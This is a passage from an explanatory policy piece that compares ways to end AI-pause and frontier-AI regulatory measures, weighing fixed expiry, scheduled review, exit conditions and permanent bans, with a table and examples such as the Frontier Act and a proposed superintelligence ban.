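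Barnett and Scher accept part of this concern. They say their preferred path carries a medium risk of locking in harmful conditions, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, though they rate an American race for dominance as worse. They also expect that regulators may have to monitor more and more computers, because better methods could let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power. Monitoring that starts with a few large data centers could therefore become much more intrusive.

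Both sides could accept a pause that legislators extend in stages, with a specific task for each stage. The first extension might require a list of the largest data centers, and the second might require a tested method for inspecting them. If governments failed to complete a task, legislators would have to decide openly whether to continue the pause. This would limit the drift that the Cato Institute essay warns about, but it would not satisfy people who think that even a brief lapse could be catastrophic.

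### Four ways to write the ending

| Design | If nobody acts | Main risk | Best use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The measure ends | It lapses while the danger remains | A halt to one model | The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit |
| Scheduled review | The measure continues | The review becomes a formality, or nobody holds it | A reporting duty | Congress's six-monthly review of national emergencies, which it has mostly skipped |
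| Exit condition | The measure continues until someone shows that the condition is met | The parties disagree about the condition, or nobody can meet it | A containment standard | The conditions for lifting an order in the Frontier Act |
| Default permanence | The measure continues until legislators repeal it | It outlives its purpose | A danger that nobody expects to pass | The proposed ban on superintelligence |

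Legislators can combine these designs. The Frontier Act, for example, gives each order an end date and conditions for lifting it earlier. A company that fixes the problem quickly can then have the order lifted early, and the order still expires if the regulator loses interest. For a containment standard, an exit condition with a scheduled review is more useful, because a missed review would leave the protection in place. Review alone has a poor record. Many American states adopted laws in the 1970s that made agencies justify their existence periodically, but Gersen reports that the reviews were expensive and that people saw little benefit from them.

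Some politicians also support making measures permanent by default. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. According to WLRN, their definition includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Courts would have to apply those words to systems that nobody has built, and Congress would have to pass another law to correct a bad definition. An exit condition would let the ban end if developers found a way to make such systems safe. Supporters of the ban could reasonably answer that legislators don't yet know how to write a test that a dangerous superintelligence would fail.
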